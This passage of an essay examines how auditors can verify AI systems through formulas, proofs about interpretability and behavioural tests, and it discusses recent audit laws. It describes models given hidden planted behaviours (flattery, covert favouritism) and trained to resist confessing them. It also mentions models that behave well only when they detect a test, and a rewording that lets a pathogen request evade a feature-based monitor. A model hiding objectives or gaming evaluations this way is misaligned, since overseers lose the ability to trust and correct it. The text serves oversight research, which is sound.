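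A local formula doesn't show where it stops being valid. In SLIME, the size of the neighborhood depends on how many real examples the user chooses to include. Covering a whole system with local formulas is also infeasible unless the system is very small. Ten inputs divided into ten ranges each give ten billion neighborhoods. If the auditor picks inputs at random, she will miss the one-in-100,000 deviation for the same reason that random tests miss it. It is also unclear what counts as a neighborhood in text, where adding the word "not" can turn a permission into a prohibition. Local formulas are more useful when someone already suspects a particular decision, such as a refused loan, and wants to know which small changes would have reversed it.

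### Finding a fault with an incomplete formula

An advocate can reply that an auditor does not always need a complete description. One counterexample disproves a claim about every input, and even a bad formula can help find one.

Suppose a developer claimed that the orbit network had learned Newtonian gravity. The formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is a bad description of the network, but it suggests a test, which is to keep the masses fixed and double the distance. Newton's force falls to a quarter, while the formula's stays the same. The auditor can then check the force the network itself predicts at each distance. If that force does not fall to a quarter, the developer's claim is false however well the formula fits, and if it does, the auditor has wasted one test.

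The same procedure could work for a language model. Suppose a formula fitted to predict whether the model goes ahead with a task depended on the cost of the action but not on whether the user had given permission. An auditor could then run the same tasks with and without permission and compare the results. She could use the formula to decide what to test without assuming it was correct.

This defense seems right, but it helps only with finding faults. When a formula contains nothing alarming, the system may still do something alarming on inputs that barely affected the fit. An auditor also needs a standard for recognizing a fault. Vafa and colleagues had Newton's law for comparison, and they used an oracle to show that their search would have found it. They acknowledge as a limitation that researchers must specify in advance which account of the world to test for, and nobody has a correct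 law of honest behavior to compare with a formula for deception.

The strange force laws also did not show why the orbit network had failed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found the poorly learned coordinates by examining how the network represents positions internally, a method from mechanistic interpretability.

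## What an auditor could certify from a formula

To certify that a system is free of a particular kind of fault, an auditor needs an argument that covers every input. A formula can provide one if the system actually follows it.

In the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²), neither sin(πx) nor y² can exceed 1 when x and y are between −1 and 1. The exponent is then at most 2, so the output is at most e², about 7.39, for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. This is the smallest correct upper limit, because the output reaches e² at x = 0.5 and y = 1.

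### From the formula to the network

In the example from Liu and colleagues, the final network is itself the formula, so the bound applies to it directly, apart from rounding. If the formula is only a surrogate, the auditor also needs a bound δ on the difference between the network's output and the formula's across the whole domain. The network's output then never exceeds 7.39 + δ in that domain.

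An average test error cannot serve as δ, because the average can be low when some deviations are large. Even the largest deviation found in testing does not bound the deviation between tested points unless the auditor knows how fast it can change.

Suppose the auditor tests the network on a grid with a spacing of 0.002, which takes about a million runs, and the largest deviation from the formula is 0.01. Suppose she can also show from the network's parameters that the deviation changes by at most 30 per unit of x and 30 per unit of y. Every point is within 0.001 of a grid point in each direction, so the deviation is at most 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.07 anywhere, and the network never exceeds 7.46. If the network had 100 inputs, she could not run such a grid and would have to derive the whole bound from the parameters.

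Bounding a single curve in a KAN is easy. The bumps that make up a spline are never negative and add up to 1, so the spline always lies between the smallest and largest of the heights cᵢ. Bounding a combination of curves is harder. For example, a KAN can compute xy as half the difference between (x + y)² and x² + y². With x and y between −1 and 1, (x + y)² lies between 0 and 4, and x² + y² between 0 and 2. An auditor who treats these two ranges as independent can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 2. The upper limit is twice the true maximum, because (x + y)² can be 4 only when x² + y² is 2. An auditor who recognizes that the formula simplifies to xy gets the exact range, −1 to 1.

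### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this connection between understanding a network and proving things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

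The networks have a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. They give larger numbers more attention and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so with the inputs 10, 20, 30 and 31, about 77% of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30.

A proof in this study consists of a calculation that takes a network's parameters and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the parameters are. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 proof strategies.

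Running a network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A much shorter proof uses the way these networks combine their inputs. If a network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The shortest proofs take around 2²¹ operations and also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. The best of these guarantees an accuracy of 70.2%, but some guarantee almost nothing.

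Shorter proofs thus gave weaker guarantees. They also tended to explain more of the network, as measured by the number of free parameters still needed to describe its behavior once the proof's assumptions hold. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were stronger for networks that fit the simplified account of attention more closely, although the relation was loose (R² was 0.41 for the strategy with the clearest trend). A guarantee can therefore serve as a grade for an explanation, and unlike most grades in interpretability, it does not depend on how convincing anyone finds the explanation.

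A guarantee of 70.2% means that the proof cannot rule out errors on the other 29.8% of sequences, though the network may get them right. Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 sequences unaccounted for, and a rare trigger could be among them. An auditor could run this network on all of those sequences, but a system with far more inputs would leave too many to test.

Gross and colleagues found that a key obstacle is the way small errors accumulate. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, much like the auditor who treats the two parts of xy as independent. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If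 so, an argument similar to the skeptics' argument about compact laws applies to proofs, because a network's main mechanism may have a short description even when the noise around it has none.

### When a proof fails

A failed proof can still be informative. A mechanism found in a network may not account for the whole network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested explanations of 100 networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on one explanation guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks but could guarantee only 0% for the others. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A proof based on a rival explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network.

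Something similar happened with the "pizza" method for modular addition. Earlier researchers knew what the network's feed-forward layer produced, but only because they had run it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the layer does it. Each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum over all the neurons approximates an integral:

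The integral of ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) over φ from −π to π is ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here k is a frequency, written without the factor of 2π/59 for a 59-hour clock, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the familiar wave that peaks at the correct answer c.

This reading shortens the proof because mathematicians know how to bound the error of approximating an area with rectangles. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so its height cannot change much across a thin rectangle. The bound depends on the widths and positions of the rectangles but not on a, b or c. One pass over the neurons therefore covers every sum, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

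The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these bounds are still more than ten times larger than the actual errors. They also limit only the error in one layer, not the share of sums that the network gets wrong.

Yip and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier account. The clock formula fits this network's overall scores better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, although the main part of the layer clearly follows the pizza method. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer for the pairs of numbers that the pizza method handles badly. An auditor who had accepted the pizza formula as complete would have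 overestimated the network's weakness on those pairs.

### How far the proofs reach

Researchers wrote all of these proofs by hand for one kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

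error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + (new error in the layer),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve.

The researchers tried this mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were useful within a single feed-forward layer but meaningless for the model as a whole. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the model's activations almost as accurately. This helps, but it doesn't remove the multiplication by K.

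Two projects from September 2026 handle larger models by proving less. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify a δ like the one the auditor needed for her formula. Their δ bounds the difference between one layer of a language model and the sparse dictionary used to interpret it, for every activation in a set. They build each set from the activations of a sentence's paraphrases.

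Paraphrases are a real concern because they can change which features are most active. In one example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen referred to microbes. After a slight rewording, the top features referred to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. In GPT-2's worst-affected layer, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap equivalent to only eight or nine of the 20 strongest features.

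The certified gaps for GPT-2 were large. In an early layer, δ was just under 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrasing causes in the model's activations, and it was larger in later layers. Retraining the dictionary for one middle layer with verification in mind cut δ by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest. This is partly because GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff also warn that a dictionary can match a layer closely and still have no feature for something unsafe.

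These certificates assume that every paraphrase keeps the activations inside the chosen set at each layer, which nobody has proved. To join the layers into a proof about the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that each layer's outputs stay within the set they assumed for the next. For the middle layer that they retrained, the set is still about five times too small. They also verify dictionaries only one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in their study, which has about two billion parameters.

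*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies claims about attention heads. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to a name when it appears a second time. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify that each head's main target stays the same when every number in the tokens' embeddings can shift by up to 0.0005. They succeeded for one head on all 60 test sentences and for the other on only one sentence. An auditor who inspected only the unaltered sentences would not have learned how differently the two heads respond to these shifts.

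However, by the researchers' own calibration, a shift two to four times as large is still only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified neighborhood of a sentence contains no other sentence. They also considered regions spanned by five paraphrases, but on a much smaller model, GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per case, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Their results for deeper layers rely partly on an error estimate from samples, which they enlarge by a safety factor, so "certified" seems slightly too strong a word for those results.

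Gross and colleagues suggest replacing proofs of worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of simple networks from their parameters, without running any examples. For wide networks, this takes much less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The researchers hope to extend the method to losses that depend mostly on rare events, which would be useful to auditors. But the networks in the paper were untrained, and an estimate gives no guarantee.

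### Rules in variables the model does not have

Gross and colleagues point out that their approach can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. "Output the largest of four numbers" is easy to specify. "Harm" and "authorized scope" are harder to specify for a language model, because its inputs are tokens and neither concept is one of them.

To prove that a model never exceeds its scope, an auditor would need a function that takes any prompt and action and returns 1 if the action is out of scope and 0 otherwise. Writing that function by hand means deciding in advance what counts as permission in every request a user might write. Training a second network to make the decision is easier, but then the proof shows only that the model never does what the second network would flag, and the auditor must audit the second network too.

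A formula in well-chosen variables moves this difficulty elsewhere. Suppose that the experiment proposed earlier, with varied costs and permissions, showed that a model goes ahead with an action exactly when

2p + r − c/100 > 1,

where p is how clearly the user permitted the action, r is how easily someone could undo it (both from 0 to 1), and c is its cost in dollars. If p is 0, the left side can't be more than 1, so the auditor has proved that the model never acts without permission. But now a user writes, "Tidy up my old accounts while I'm away," and the model considers deleting one. Somebody has to decide whether p is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the proof is of no help with that.

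Andrew Dickson raises a broader version of this problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data on starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He says engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that advocates of verified AI mostly dismiss them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that specifying biological harm would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not yet know what much of human RNA does. He favors using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

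Advocates of guaranteed safety accept many of the specific objections but draw a different conclusion. They concede that engineers rarely use formal methods today and that this is some evidence of serious difficulties. But they expect much more powerful adversaries within a decade, against which ordinary testing would be inadequate. They also expect AI systems to become good enough at mathematics to make proofs and verified software easy to produce.

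The prediction about mathematics looks sound, but it addresses only part of Dickson's objection. An AI system that proves theorems well can shorten the search for a proof. It may also translate an informal rule into a formal one, but a person still has to judge whether the translation means what people intended. The advocates have a stronger case for rules about computers, such as a rule that a program may contact only the addresses on a list. Chip designers already do something similar when they prove small units correct and run randomized tests on the larger design. A developer could put a verified gate that enforces the address rule between a language model and the outside world without having a formula for the model. The gate would block unlisted addresses, but it would not stop the model from sending the wrong file to a listed one.

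Tests avoid much of the specification problem because a judge has to decide only the cases in front of her. She can recognize that deleting a particular account went too far without a definition that covers every other case.

### Auditing models with planted behavior

Auditors' success on real systems is hard to measure because nobody knows which faults they missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *AuditBench* by planting the faults. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behavior. The researchers give an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate each model, then compare the tools by how often the agent finds the hidden behavior.

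The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. This behavioral method needs neither a formula nor a circuit. The way researchers had planted a behavior also greatly affected how hard it was to audit. Models that had learned the behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made the audits harder still.

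The benchmark tests auditing tools on planted behaviors, much as compiled networks could test interpretability tools, with the advantage that its subjects are language models. But a tool that scores well on planted behaviors may do worse at finding an objective that arises by accident in ordinary training, which could be less distinct or more thoroughly mixed with useful behavior. Even if a tool found all 14 planted behaviors, an auditor could not certify on that basis that another model has no such behaviors.

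### What the audit laws ask for

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, requires these audits of developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Wilson Sonsini.

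Each developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which described the bill before it became law, says the auditor evaluates whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026).

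The internal controls here are the company's, not the model's. Illinois does not seem to require an account of how a model computes its outputs, so a developer could probably pass the audit even if nobody understood what determines when its model asks for permission. The access provision could still matter if a company promised in its framework to examine a model's internal features before each release. The auditor would then presumably have to check that the company had done so, and might need the model's parameters to check the results.

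California's AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CIO Dive also reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with SB 813, a law on how outside organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. A legislative digest that CalMatters published while AB 1405 was still a bill describes a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers at auditing firms, with removal from the registry as one penalty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that an early version also set minimum standards for any AI audit that state law requires. None of these provisions requires an explanation of a model's internals either.

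It is sensible for the law to start by requiring audits of whether a company did what it promised, because auditors can already check this. Current methods can't explain a leading model's computation, so companies required to provide an explanation might offer one that is persuasive but unfaithful.

### Four questions and three kinds of evidence

| Audit question | Formula | Circuit | Behavioral tests |
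|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do on untested inputs? | Answers for a whole domain, if the auditor can bound the system's deviation from the formula | Answers for similar prompts, with proofs only for very small neighborhoods | Answer only if the untested inputs resemble the tested ones |
| Which inputs trigger a forbidden action? | The auditor can solve for them, if the rule uses the formula's variables and the fit has not missed a rare trigger | Can suggest inputs to try, as with the long nested lists | Find the triggers that a search reaches, but cannot show that none remain |
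| Does it pursue an unintended objective? | Little help unless it describes internal steps in variables with known meanings | The most direct evidence, if the dictionary has a feature for the objective | Can expose one through behavior, unless the system behaves well whenever it detects a test |
| Is the developer's claim true? | Can settle an exact claim about a small system | Can disprove a claim about how the system works | Can check rates and comparisons, and disprove a claim about every input |

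The wording of a developer's claim largely determines what kind of evidence it needs. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within scope is a comparison, so a fair sample of tasks and a reliable judge would be enough to check it. Sampling could not establish that the model never leaves its scope. Even if an auditor ran 54,000 tasks, drawn at random from customers' requests, and found no violation, she could say with 95% confidence only that the true violation rate is below about one in 18,000.
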